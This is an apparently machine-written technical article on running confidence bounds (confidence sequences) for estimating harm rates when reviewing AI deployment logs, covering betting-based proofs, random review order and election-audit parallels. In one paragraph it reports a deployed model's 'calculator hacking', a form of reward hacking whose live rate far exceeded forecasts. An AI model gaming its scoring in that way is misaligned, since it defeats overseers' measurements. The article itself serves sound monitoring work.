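# Running confidence bounds on harm rates in AI deployment logs, and the assumption of random review order

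## Estimating a harm rate from a reviewed log

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's logged interactions that meet a written definition of harm. Teams that operate or audit chatbots and software agents usually estimate it by reading a sample of the log, since a busy service produces far more text than people can read. Reading is slow, so a reviewer would like to stop once it is clear whether the rate is below the team's tolerance, the highest rate it is willing to accept. Running confidence bounds, which statisticians call confidence sequences, allow this kind of stopping, unlike ordinary confidence intervals, but their strongest guarantees assume that the reviewer reads the interactions in random order.

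### Logs and labels

A deployment log holds whatever the operator's software recorded while the system was in use. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists user messages and instructions, the model's replies and sometimes its intermediate reasoning, calls to outside tools and their output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. To measure harm, a reviewer picks a unit of the log, reads it with as much context as the definition of harm requires, and records 1 if it meets the definition and 0 if it does not. The harm rate is the average of these scores over a stated population.

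Most of the difficulty is in defining harm. Whether a reply was harmful is partly a judgement, unlike whether a tool call failed. For labels that depend on judgement, Dubois and colleagues advise using several human raters and combining their ratings by majority vote or with a statistical model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI uses detailed written guides to such conversations but warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines the guides.

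Labelling errors distort the estimated harm rate more when harm is rarer. Suppose 0.1% of interactions are harmful, and a reviewer catches all of them but also wrongly marks 1% of harmless interactions as harmful. The reviewer then labels about 1.1% of interactions harmful, eleven times the true rate. A confidence bound can't correct this, because it is calculated from the same labels. In the calculations below, we assume the labels are correct.

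### Turns, conversations and users

The same labels give different harm rates depending on whether the reviewer counts turns (single replies by the model), conversations or users. For example, a log might have 50 users, 200 conversations and 1,000 turns, with six harmful turns. A conversation or a user counts as harmful if at least one of its turns is harmful. The six harmful turns might come from two users across four conversations, or from six users with one harmful conversation each.

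| Unit | Number in the log | Harm rate, two users affected | Harm rate, six users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Conversation | 200 | 2% | 3% |
| User | 50 | 4% | 12% |

A team that tolerates a harm rate of up to 1% passes if it counts turns but fails if it counts conversations. The turn rate is also the same whether two people encountered the harm or six.

The share of conversations containing harm also depends on their length. If every turn independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a five-turn conversation has a 0.5% chance of containing harm and a fifty-turn conversation has a 4.9% chance. In practice, the chance probably varies between turns. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. Labeling each turn separately also misses some harm, because the signals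 may be spread across messages that look ordinary individually, as OpenAI has noted of its work on self-harm and harm to others.

Published figures show the same gap between units. In 2025 OpenAI put the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07%, and the share of messages with such signs at 0.01%, a sevenfold difference for the same traffic. These figures count signs of distress in users, not harmful replies. The ratio between its suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, means very little because the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts.

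The population needs to be defined as carefully as the unit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT per 100,000 turns in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A model judge (a language model that labels in place of a human) assessed only the final assistant turn of each conversation it received. The team excluded enterprise customers, API traffic, temporary chats and every conversation with a file attachment, and says the rates best represent the remaining traffic.

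### Why an ordinary interval fails under repeated looks

Suppose a reviewer decides in advance to read 300 turns, drawn at random from a very large log, and finds three harmful ones. The estimated harm rate is 1%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The 95% means that if many reviewers each drew their own 300 turns and computed an interval the same way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the log's harm rate.

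That is different from a 95% probability that this particular interval is right. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives an example in which searchers watch two bubbles surface near a hidden hatch. Each bubble is equally likely to come up on either side of the hatch, and the searchers take the stretch between the bubbles as their interval. Both bubbles come up on the same side half the time, so the procedure has 50% coverage. But if the bubbles are more than five metres apart, the set-up of the example guarantees that the hatch lies between them.

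This kind of coverage applies to a bound computed once, at a sample size fixed before labeling begins. Suppose a team wants to show that the harm rate is below 2%. It computes a 95% upper bound after every review and plans to stop the first time the bound drops below 2%. If the true rate is exactly 2%, any such stop would be a mistake.

With no harm found, the exact binomial bound first drops below 2% at review 149. If the true harm rate is 2%, the chance of 149 clean reviews is 4.9%, which is within the 5% error the team accepted. But a team that has found one harm by then keeps reviewing. The bound next drops below 2% at review 236 if the team has still found only one harm, and this adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a mistake. Review 313, with two harms, adds another 1.8. After these three opportunities, the chance of a false all-clear is 9.3%, nearly double the nominal 5%, and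 most of the log is still unread.

Each of those bounds is valid on its own at its own sample size. The problem is that the team chooses among them, keeping one that is favorable by chance and ignoring the others. This is informally called "peeking", the term used in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). In an endless stream of independent interactions, the team would be certain to stop wrongly at some point, and a few hundred looks are enough to raise the error rate well above its nominal level. In simulated rankings of tied language models, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found errors in 30% to 51% of runs after 200 looks at a nominal 5% level.

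### A bound that holds at every look

A running bound covers all the looks with a single error allowance. Write θ for the target quantity, the exact number that the bound should contain, and $C_t$ for the interval that the reviewer computes after $t$ reviews. The intervals form a running bound with coverage $1-\alpha$ if

$$\Pr(\text{there is any } t \text{ at which } \theta \notin C_t) \le \alpha .$$

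With α = 0.05, in at least 95% of reviews, every interval from the first interaction to the last contains the target θ. A fixed-sample interval satisfies only the weaker condition $\Pr(\theta \notin C_n) \le \alpha$ at a single $n$ that the reviewer chose beforehand. A team that only wants to show that the rate is low can use just the upper ends of the intervals.

This definition lets the reviewer stop for any reason, as *Confidence sequences* (Ramdas, 2018) shows with a short argument. If the reviewer stops at review $T$ and the interval at $T$ misses θ, then at least one interval in the sequence misses θ, and the probability of that is at most α. This holds however the reviewer chose $T$, whether because the budget ran out, a manager set a deadline, or the estimate looked good. It also holds if the reviewer looks back over the whole sequence afterwards and picks the most favorable interval.

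The converse also holds. A procedure that is safe under every stopping rule must be safe under the rule "stop at the first interval that misses θ", which is possible only if all its intervals contain θ simultaneously with the stated confidence. The definition is therefore no stricter than free stopping requires. It does not cover a reviewer who changes the definition of harm partway through, because that changes θ.

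In practice, a team will often want a rule with two stopping conditions. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives such a rule for a yes-or-no violation rate. Review stops when the upper limit is at or below the tolerance, or when the lower limit is above it. Until one of these happens, the reviewer either keeps reading or gives up and reports the current interval.

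The simplest way to build a running bound is to divide α among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work internally, gives look number $n$ the share $6\alpha/(\pi^2 n^2)$. For α = 0.05, the first look gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the shares of all possible looks add up to 5%. Each look then uses an ordinary interval with its share as the error level, which is stricter than α and makes the interval wider. After 1,000 reviews, this method gives the estimate plus or minus 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the same inequality applied once at a planned sample size of 1,000.

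An interval that wide is useless for harm rates around 1%, but much of the width comes from the crude method. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed a running bound that stays within a factor of two of the usual fixed-sample width while the sample size grows by five orders of magnitude. Because the running bound is still wider, a team that will look at the results only once should use a fixed-sample interval.

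### From Wald to language models

Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis at Columbia University during the Second World War to inspect manufactured goods with fewer measurements, and published it in 1945. His tests came with a prescribed stopping rule. Sources differ on who first had the idea of a confidence sequence. Paulson (1969), in *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations*, traced such sequences to chapter 10 of Wald's book, while *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits Herbert Robbins with defining the concept in a 1967 paper with Donald Darling. Robbins moved from designing one stopping rule to developing procedures that remain valid under any stopping rule. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) presents his work as an extension of Wald's testing to estimation, two decades later.

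The method became popular again through online experiments and through algorithms that pick the best of several options from noisy trials. In the experiments, companies show two versions of a web page to random visitors and watch the results as they arrive. The 2018 paper by Howard and colleagues relies much less than the older work on particular probability distributions. By 2026, researchers were using the bounds to evaluate language models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* applies them to leaderboards. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, where the evaluator checks the uncertainty after each question and stops when the estimate is good enough.

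### The rate in this log and the rate next month

A closed log, like a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, is a finite list to which nothing more is added. All turns from September would be one example. The log's harm rate is fixed, even if nobody knows it yet. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas built their bounds for this case. They treat every item as fixed and only the review order as random, with each unread item equally likely to come next.

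They illustrate it with an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls. In their example run, the 95% running bounds for the two colours stopped overlapping after 61 draws, so one could stop there and declare a green majority with 939 balls still in the urn. A 65-to-35 split is much easier to establish than a harm rate below 1%. Drawing all 1,000 balls gives the exact totals, and the bound shrinks to a single point.

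The system's future harm rate is a different quantity from the log's harm rate, and it remains uncertain even after a complete review of the log. Suppose a team reads all 10,000 turns from a month and finds 40 harmful. The month's harm rate is exactly 0.4%, but the 95% interval for the process that produced those turns runs from about 0.29% to 0.54%. Even that interval rests on the most favorable assumptions, that turns are independent and the process never changes. The statistician W. Edwards Deming made the same distinction in 1950 between "enumerative" studies, which inform decisions about the material on the list, and "analytic" studies, which inform decisions about the process that generated it.

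The process that generates a log can change a lot. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, and in 11 of them the rates under GPT-5.4 and its predecessor differed by a factor of at least 1.5. Even a perfect audit of the older model's log would have given poor estimates of the newer model's rates in those 11 categories.

The same team also tried to forecast the new rates before release by having the new model answer excerpts from old conversations. For a kind of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored) that they call calculator hacking, they forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live system, and much less to a change in what users asked. A confidence bound on the simulated replies would not have accounted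 for those differences, because it bounds the rate in the simulation and its width reflects only how many replies the judge has labelled.

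## What is proved when the review order is random

The strongest running bounds apply to a closed log, and their proofs depend on one random event, the shuffle that decides which interaction the reviewer reads next. In symbols, the log in the model of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas has $N$ fixed labels $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each 0 or 1, and the target quantity θ is their average. If $X_t$ is the label the reviewer records at review $t$, the model assumes only that

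$$X_t \mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1} \;\sim\; \text{Uniform}(\text{labels of the unread interactions}).$$

The proof does not depend on how the log came about. One user may have produced hundreds of the conversations, the harm may have occurred on a single night, and the operator may have replaced the model halfway through the month. The proof still holds because the shuffle scatters these patterns through the review order.

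It does need labels that stay the same whenever the reviewer gets to them. A reviewer who becomes stricter or more tired over several weeks is changing the $x$'s during the review, and then the guarantee no longer applies. (Some running bounds do without random order, but they bound a different quantity.)

### Betting against the tolerance

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* presents the proof as a game played with imaginary money. To show that θ is below a tolerance $m$, the team bets against the null hypothesis that θ is at or above $m$.

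The team starts with a capital of 1. Before each review it stakes a fraction $c$ of its current capital on the next interaction being harmless. If the interaction turns out to be harmful, the stake is gone. If it is harmless, the team wins an amount that would make the bet fair if a share $m_t$ of the unread interactions were harmful. So each review multiplies the capital by

$$1-c \ \text{ after a harmful interaction}, \qquad 1+\frac{c\,m_t}{1-m_t} \ \text{ after a harmless one.}$$

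With a tolerance of 1% and a stake of half the capital, a harmless conversation adds about 0.505% to the capital and a harmful one halves it. If exactly 1% of the unread conversations are harmful, the average gain is 99% of 0.505% and the average loss is 1% of 50%. Both come to 0.5%, so the team neither gains nor loses on average.

Now let $\theta_t$ be the true share of harm among the unread interactions. Because the next one is a uniform draw from them, the expected multiplier is

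$$\theta_t(1-c)+(1-\theta_t)\left(1+\frac{c\,m_t}{1-m_t}\right)=1+\frac{c\,(m_t-\theta_t)}{1-m_t}.$$

This is at most 1 whenever $\theta_t$ is at least $m_t$, so under the null hypothesis the capital can't grow on average, whatever stake the team picks. Such a process is a supermartingale. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) states the one-sided version, in which a single game against the rate $m$ also covers every rate above it, so the team needs only one game to test "1% or more".

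The stake must lie between 0 and 1, so that the capital never becomes negative. The team may use all the labels so far to choose the stake, but it must choose before it knows anything about the next interaction.

The last step uses Ville's inequality (1939). A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching $1/\alpha$, which is 20 when α = 0.05. To see why, suppose the team stops betting as soon as its capital reaches 20 and keeps the money until the log runs out. Not betting is the same as staking zero, so the expected final capital is still at most 1. The final capital is at least 20 in runs that reached 20 and at least 0 in the rest. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, the average would exceed 1, contradicting that bound.

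With α = 5%, the team can therefore reject "1% or more" the first time its capital reaches 20. If the log's harm rate is 1% or more, the chance that the team's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

To get a bound instead of a yes-or-no answer, the team plays the same game against every candidate rate at once. The upper bound is the lowest rate against which the capital has reached 20. After 1,000 harmless conversations from a very large log, half stakes give an upper bound of about 0.60%. The team may keep the lowest upper bound so far, because the guarantee covers all the bounds simultaneously.

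### How the null mean moves

In a closed log, each review changes what remains. If the whole log had a harm rate of exactly $m$, it would contain $Nm$ harmful interactions. Write $S_{t-1}$ for the number of harmful interactions found in the first $t-1$ reviews. The rest would then be among the $N-t+1$ unread ones, which gives

$$m_t=\frac{Nm-S_{t-1}}{N-t+1}.$$

The betting odds use $m_t$ as the null mean. The true share $\theta_t$ follows the same formula with $\theta$ in place of $m$, so if $\theta$ is at least $m$ at the start, $\theta_t$ is at least $m_t$ throughout.

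For a log of 100,000 conversations and a tolerance of 1%, the null hypothesis is that at least 1,000 conversations are harmful. After 593 harmless reviews, all 1,000 would have to be among the remaining 99,407, so the null mean rises from 1% to 1.006%. After 50,000 harmless reviews, it would be 2%. Each harmless review is slight evidence against the null hypothesis and also slightly improves the team's odds.

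In two extreme cases, counting is enough and no betting is needed. If fewer unread conversations remain than the number of further harmful ones required for the null hypothesis to be true, the rate is certainly below the tolerance. If the reviewer has already found 1,000 harmful conversations, the rate is certainly not below the tolerance.

### One log, several stakes

Suppose a team reads this log in random order, with α = 5%, and finds no harm. How soon it can stop depends on the stake.

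With a full stake ($c=1$), each harmless review multiplies the capital by $1/(1-m_t)$. If the null mean stayed at 1%, the capital would pass 20 at review 299, since $0.99^{-299}\approx 20.2$. Updating the null mean brings this down to 298. No other stake reaches 20 sooner when every conversation is harmless, but a single harmful one reduces the capital to zero, and it can't recover. In a log with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the tolerance, about 26% of full-stake runs would fail this way.

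With a half stake, the capital grows by a factor of about 1.00505 per harmless review and passes 20 at review 595, or 593 with the updated null mean. A harmful conversation halves the capital, and about 138 harmless ones restore it, so the team can continue after finding harm. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* suggests capping stakes at one half or three quarters. At three quarters, the team needs 397 harmless reviews to pass 20, and each harmful one adds another 184.

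The paper also gives a formula that sets the stake from the variance of the labels so far. With no harm found, the formula gives a stake above the cap at every review, so this example uses the half stake throughout. If the team wants a lower bound as well as an upper one, it splits its starting capital between two games, and each half has to grow to 40 times its size. That takes 733 harmless reviews at half stakes instead of 595.

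Most logs contain some harm, so the zero-harm figures are a best case. For other rates, the useful quantity is the average change in the logarithm of the capital per review. At half stakes and a true harm rate θ it is about

$$(1-\theta)\ln(1.00505)-\theta\ln 2 .$$

Dividing ln 20 by this gives the typical stopping point, which is about 690 reviews at a true rate of 0.1% and about 1,940 at 0.5%. These figures assume the null mean stays at 1%. Updating it makes both slightly smaller. Individual runs vary a lot. At 0.1%, about 55% of runs find no harm and stop at about 595 reviews, while a minority, by chance, go past 1,000.

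The average change reaches zero at a harm rate of about 0.72%. If the rate is between that and 1%, the log meets the tolerance, but a team betting half its capital will usually lose money and may read for a very long time without being able to show this. Smaller stakes work better in this range. The stake with the fastest average growth is $1-\theta/m$, which is 90% of the capital if the true rate is 0.1%, 50% if it is 0.5% and 20% if it is 0.8%. Even with the best stake, showing that a log with a rate of 0.8% meets the tolerance takes on the order of 14,000 reviews.

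The team doesn't know θ, so it has to guess. A bad guess means more reviews but doesn't raise the error rate above 5%. The team can also hedge by splitting its capital between several stakes, because the sum of several such games is still a supermartingale. With half the capital on a full stake and half on a half stake, 352 harmless reviews are enough. If one conversation is harmful, the team loses the first half of its capital and needs 871 reviews in all, compared with 734 if it had used half stakes from the start.

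### Three families of formulas

Computing the betting bound usually requires a numerical search. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas earlier gave three bounds for random order that are easier to write down.

The first is the prior-posterior-ratio bound, which borrows the machinery of Bayesian statistics. The team puts a "working prior" $\pi_0(n)$ on the number $n$ of harmful interactions in the log and updates it after each review to a posterior $\pi_t(n)$. The bound keeps every $n$ for which

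$$R_t(n)=\frac{\pi_0(n)}{\pi_t(n)}<\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

At the true $n$ this ratio is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one, so Ville's inequality applies again. The guarantee doesn't depend on the prior being right. It only has to give every possible $n$ some weight, and the team has to choose it without looking at the labels. With a beta-binomial prior with parameters $a$ and $b$, and $S$ harmful interactions in $t$ reviews, the ratio has the closed form

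$$R_t(n)=\frac{B(a+S,\;b+t-S)}{B(a,b)}\cdot\frac{\binom{N}{n}}{\binom{N-t}{n-S}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The uniform prior has $a=b=1$. If the reviewer has found no harm, the formula then reduces to the full-stake capital divided by $t+1$, and the team needs 984 harmless reviews (979 with the exact counts) instead of 299.

The figure is that high because the uniform prior covers every harm rate from 0% to 100%, though nobody expected 40% of the conversations to be harmful. With $a=1$ and $b=100$, a prior whose mean is about 1%, the figure drops to 472. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend the uniform prior for people who have no idea of the answer, but they also found that the penalty for using a more concentrated prior is relatively small when that prior is wrong. For rare harm, a prior concentrated near zero seems the better choice.

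*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (Ryu and Wornell, 2024) also gives this closed form and proposes a modified version for sampling without replacement. The modified formula is unsafe to use as printed. In a log of two conversations, one of them harmful, it divides by zero after the first review and excludes the true harm rate, whichever conversation is reviewed first.

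The Hoeffding-type bound uses only the fact that labels lie between 0 and 1. Its one-sided form, with a constant tuning number λ, is

$$\theta\le\hat\mu_t+\frac{t\lambda^2/8+\ln(1/\alpha)}{\lambda\,(t+A_t)},\qquad A_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{i-1}{N-i+1}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ is an estimate of the harm rate that allows for the interactions already used up:

$$\hat\mu_t=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(X_i+\frac{1}{N-i+1}\sum_{j<i}X_j\right)}{t+A_t}.$$

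The term $A_t$ is the gain from not reading anything twice. It is roughly $t^2/2N$ while the reviewer has read only a small part of the log, and at review 593 it is worth less than two reviews. The bound holds at every $t$ but is tightest at one sample size $t_0$, which the team chooses by setting $\lambda=\sqrt{8\ln(1/\alpha)/t_0}$.

This bound is loose when harm is rare. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) explains that Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs when half the labels are 1. At a harm rate of 1%, the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The ordinary fixed-sample Hoeffding bound therefore needs about 15,000 harmless conversations to get below 1%, and the version with $A_t$ needs about 13,050. Hoeffding-type bounds are reasonable when roughly half of the conversations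 have the property being measured.

The empirical-Bernstein-type bound replaces the worst case with the variation seen so far:

$$\theta\le\hat\mu_t(\lambda)+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}g(\lambda_i)\,(X_i-\hat\mu_{i-1})^2}{N\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_i/(N-i+1)},\qquad g(\lambda)=-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and may depend on earlier labels, and $\hat\mu_t(\lambda)$ is the same estimate as before with these weights. When every label and the initial guess $\hat\mu_0$ are 0, the sum over squared differences is zero. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cap $\lambda_i$ at one half. At that cap, the team needs 600 reviews if it finds no harm, and each harmful conversation adds about 139 reviews because the penalty and the shift in the estimate add up to ln 2. The method at this cap is almost exactly the half-stake bet in different notation.

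The table compares the methods for the 100,000 conversations, a 1% tolerance and α = 5%.

| Method | No harm, null mean fixed at 1% | No harm, without replacement | One harm found, null mean fixed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stake | 299 | 298 | never stops |
| Half stake | 595 | 593 | 734 |
| Empirical-Bernstein-type, λ = ½ | 600 | 598 | about 738 |
| Ratio, uniform prior | 984 | 979 | 1,262 |
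| Ratio, prior with a = 1 and b = 100 | 472 | 471 | 717 |
| Hoeffding, sample size fixed in advance | 14,979 | about 13,050 | about 15,180 |

The ratio bound also guards against rates that are too low, unlike the one-sided methods in the table, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. For independent draws, Shekhar and Ramdas proved that betting intervals are at least as narrow in large samples as the best empirical-Bernstein intervals. They also showed that betting intervals match the narrowest width any valid method can achieve, up to a constant factor and a logarithmic term. For a team with yes-or-no labels and rare harm, the main choice is between a capped bet and a ratio bound with a sensible prior. The differences between those two are small compared with the effort of finding a few more harmful conversations.

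### When the tolerance allows only a few harmful conversations

Updating the null mean saves a review or two at a tolerance of 1%. It matters much more at 1 in 10,000, where the null hypothesis requires at least ten harmful conversations among the 100,000.

If the reviewer put each conversation back after reading it, a full stake would require about 29,960 harmless reviews. Without replacement, about 25,900 are enough. By then the reviewer has read about a quarter of the log, and all ten harmful conversations would have to be among the remaining 74,100. The chance that a random sample of this size misses all ten is about $0.741^{10}$, or 5%.

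By the same reasoning, any log whose tolerance corresponds to ten harmful interactions requires reviewing about 26% of its contents. For example, a log of 1,000 conversations with a tolerance of 1% requires 258 harmless reviews.

These figures again assume full stakes, which are lost if a single harmful conversation turns up. Half stakes need about 45,100 harmless reviews without replacement, or 59,900 with it. Showing that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000 in a log of this size therefore means reading a quarter to a half of the log, even if it contains no harmful conversations. A larger log would require reviewing a smaller share of the conversations, but at least as many of them.

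### The estimate at stopping is biased

The bound is valid whenever the team stops. Under random order, the share of harmful conversations in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate if the sample size was fixed in advance, but not if the team stops once the evidence looks good enough. In that case the labels affect when the team stops, and it tends to stop just after a stretch with unusually few harmful conversations.

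The half-stake review shows how large the effect can be. With a true harm rate of 0.1% and a null mean fixed at 1%, about 55% of reviews stop after 595 conversations with no harm found and give an estimate of zero. Another 29% stop after 734 conversations with one harmful conversation found and give an estimate of 0.136%. Reviews that find more harm run longer and give higher estimates. The average estimate across all reviews is about 0.08%, a fifth below the true rate.

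Reviews that happen to find a lot of harm early continue, so later harmless conversations can lower their observed harm rate, while reviews that happen to find little harm early stop before later conversations can raise theirs.

The running bound avoids this problem because its 5% error allowance covers every stopping point at once, but the estimate has no such protection. A team that stops early should therefore report the upper bound first. If it also needs an unbiased estimate, it can decide beforehand to read a fixed number of conversations, such as 2,000, regardless of what it finds, and use the running bound only to announce sooner that the harm rate is acceptably low.

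### Newer intervals for a planned sample size

Two papers from 2026 give narrower intervals for sampling without replacement, and both are for a sample size fixed in advance.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas derive their stakes from the bets that would be best in an idealised version of the problem, where the running total behaves like a random path that must return to zero when the log runs out. The stakes depend on the planned sample size $n$, and the guarantee covers only the interval computed at $n$. In simulations of 99% intervals with half of the population sampled, their intervals were substantially narrower than the earlier betting ones for moderate and large populations. A review that stops after reading 0.6% of a log is very different from that setting. For yes-or-no labels and a planned sample size, the team can also use the exact hypergeometric interval, which Martinez-Taboada and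 Ramdas mention as a benchmark and which requires no betting.

*Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) proves a lower limit on the width of any valid confidence interval and constructs an interval that comes close to it. The result requires $\ln(1/\alpha)$ to be much larger than $(k+1)\ln N$, where $k$ is the number of possible label values. With yes-or-no labels and 100,000 conversations, $(k+1)\ln N$ is about 35, while at a 5% error level $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is only 3. The error level would have to be far below $10^{-15}$ for the theory to apply, so it is of very little use to a team working at 5%. Shekhar and Ramdas also say that their interval has limited direct practical use, because the approximations behind it can be loose in finite samples.

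Neither paper replaces the running bounds for a team that wants to stop early. Both are more useful to a team that has set a fixed amount to read and intends to read all of it.

### Election audits

Election auditors have used the same model for years. A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly chosen paper ballots that continues until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. The statistician Philip Stark first set out the idea in 2008, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026). In *RiLACS*, Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) reworked these audits to use running bounds.

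In a contest between Alice and Bob, a vote for Alice counts as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. Alice won if and only if the average score is above ½. The auditor draws ballots in random order, updates a lower bound on the average after each one, and confirms the result once that bound is above ½. If Alice did not win, the auditor can confirm her only if the lower bound is above the true average, which happens with probability at most α. A harm review works the same way, except that it uses an upper bound, which must fall below a tolerance.

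Their web application simulates such audits for Canada's 2019 federal election, using the recorded vote totals. In the riding of Waterloo, Ontario, the Liberal candidate received 31,085 of 63,708 votes, and the simulated audit confirmed the win after roughly 160 ballots.

An auditor who expects the announced totals to be about right can use them to set the stakes, just as a team can use an expected harm rate. Waudby-Smith and colleagues found that small errors in the totals had little effect on the length of the audit, but larger ones could change it considerably. The risk limit holds whether the errors are small or large.

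Their treatment of several contests also applies to several kinds of harm. Suppose a team wants to certify that self-harm encouragement, fraud and privacy violations are all below their tolerances. It can test each at 5% on the same sample, without making any test stricter, if it announces the result only once all three pass. If one of the rates is too high, the team can make a false announcement only by passing the test for that rate, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If the team instead plans to announce whichever categories pass, it has to divide the 5% among all three.

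Election audits also have a fallback that most log reviews lack. If the sample never confirms the winner, the auditors end up counting every ballot, and officials may switch to a full count at any point without raising the risk of confirming the wrong winner. A team with 100,000 conversations will usually run out of money before it can review them all. Failing to show that the harm rate is below the tolerance is not evidence that the rate is too high, so the team should report that it could not show this, along with its current upper bound.

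### Making the order random

A team has to randomize the review order itself, because the log arrives sorted by time or by user. Reading "a bit from everywhere" does not amount to a uniform draw. The following procedure produces the random order that the proof assumes.

1. Close the log. The team fixes the start and end of the period and adds nothing afterwards, because the null mean depends on $N$. Conversations that arrive later belong to a different log.
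2. List the units. If the harm rate is per conversation, each conversation gets exactly one line. Duplicates would give some conversations a higher chance of selection, which calls for a different kind of bound.
3. Fix the rules. The definition of harm, the tolerance, α and the method for setting stakes all have to be on paper before anyone reads a label.
4. Fix a seed and shuffle. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, and anyone with the list and the seed can reproduce the order. The team should draw it once, after it has closed the list, ideally by a method that it doesn't control. Someone who tries several seeds and keeps a convenient order has undone the randomisation.
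5. Read in the shuffled order and skip nothing. If reviewers put off long or unpleasant conversations, the next label is no longer a uniform draw from the unread ones, and the early part of the review will probably look too clean.
6. Count unreadable items as harmful. The file may be corrupted, or the conversation may be in a language that no reviewer understands. Scoring these items as 1 can only raise the measured rate, so if the measured rate is below the tolerance, the true one is too.

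Step 5 is easy to break when several reviewers work in parallel. Harmless conversations are often quicker to judge, so if labels enter the calculation as they are finished, the early ones will include too many zeros. The team should enter labels in the shuffled order and wait for the slow ones. It can still work in batches, for example by checking the bound after every 50 conversations, because the guarantee holds after every conversation.

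Step 6 can add a lot of reading. At half stakes and a 1% tolerance, each unreadable conversation requires about 138 additional harmless reviews, the same as a harmful one. If 1% of the log is unreadable, the measured rate is already at the tolerance, and no amount of reading can justify an all-clear. If the team counts the unreadable files before the review starts, it can repair them or narrow the stated population to the conversations it can read, as long as it does so before the shuffle and says so in the result.

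## What running bounds say about logs read in time order

A team may read a log in time order because it wants results before the log closes, or because nobody shuffled it. Some running bounds stay valid in that case, but they bound a quantity other than the log's harm rate.

### The average chance of harm so far

In a shuffled review the labels are fixed and the order is random. In time order the order is fixed too, so a probability statement needs some other source of chance. The usual model treats each label as the outcome of a random event. Let $p_i$ be the chance that interaction $i$ is harmful, given everything that happened in the interactions before it. This chance may change at any moment and for any reason. The running bound then covers the average of these chances over the first $t$ interactions:

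$$\bar p_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i .$$

If the first 600 conversations each had a 0.1% chance of being harmful and the next 300 each had a 0.4% chance, the average chance over all 900 is 0.2%. Howard and colleagues call this average the average conditional expectation. With the stated confidence, their main bound for labels between 0 and 1 contains it at every $t$. The bound doesn't require the labels to be independent or to have the same harm rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call the same average the running risk when the data are independent.

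This average differs from the log's harm rate mainly because it leaves out unread interactions. A complete review determines the log's harm rate, but the average remains uncertain even then. The average is not a forecast, because it doesn't include the next interaction.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents in repeated attempts, is unusually explicit about what its running bound covers. The system has "gates" that check an agent's work, and a false accept occurs when a gate passes defective work. The paper reports a running bound for the "log-mean", the average chance of a false accept over the recorded attempts, and calls it an audit quantity that does not describe future attempts. One of the team's earlier write-ups had quoted a figure for a single component at a fixed time as if it described the whole product. The software now prints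 the name of the target quantity next to the number.

### Which methods still work

The corrections for sampling without replacement have to go, because they rely on the unread interactions being in random order. What remains is often almost as quick. Howard and colleagues give an explicit 95% interval for time order, the observed harm rate plus or minus

$$\frac{1.7\sqrt{V(\ln\ln 2V+3.8)}+3.4\ln\ln 2V+13}{t}.$$

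Here $V$ is the sum of squared differences between each label and the average of the labels before it, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. When harm is rare, $V$ is close to the number of harmful interactions found. If no harm is found, the margin is 14.9 divided by $t$, so the upper limit falls below 1% after 1,491 reviews. Their theorem also allows simpler one-sided versions, such as the empirical-Bernstein-type bound with a constant weight of one half, which needs 600 reviews to reach the same limit.

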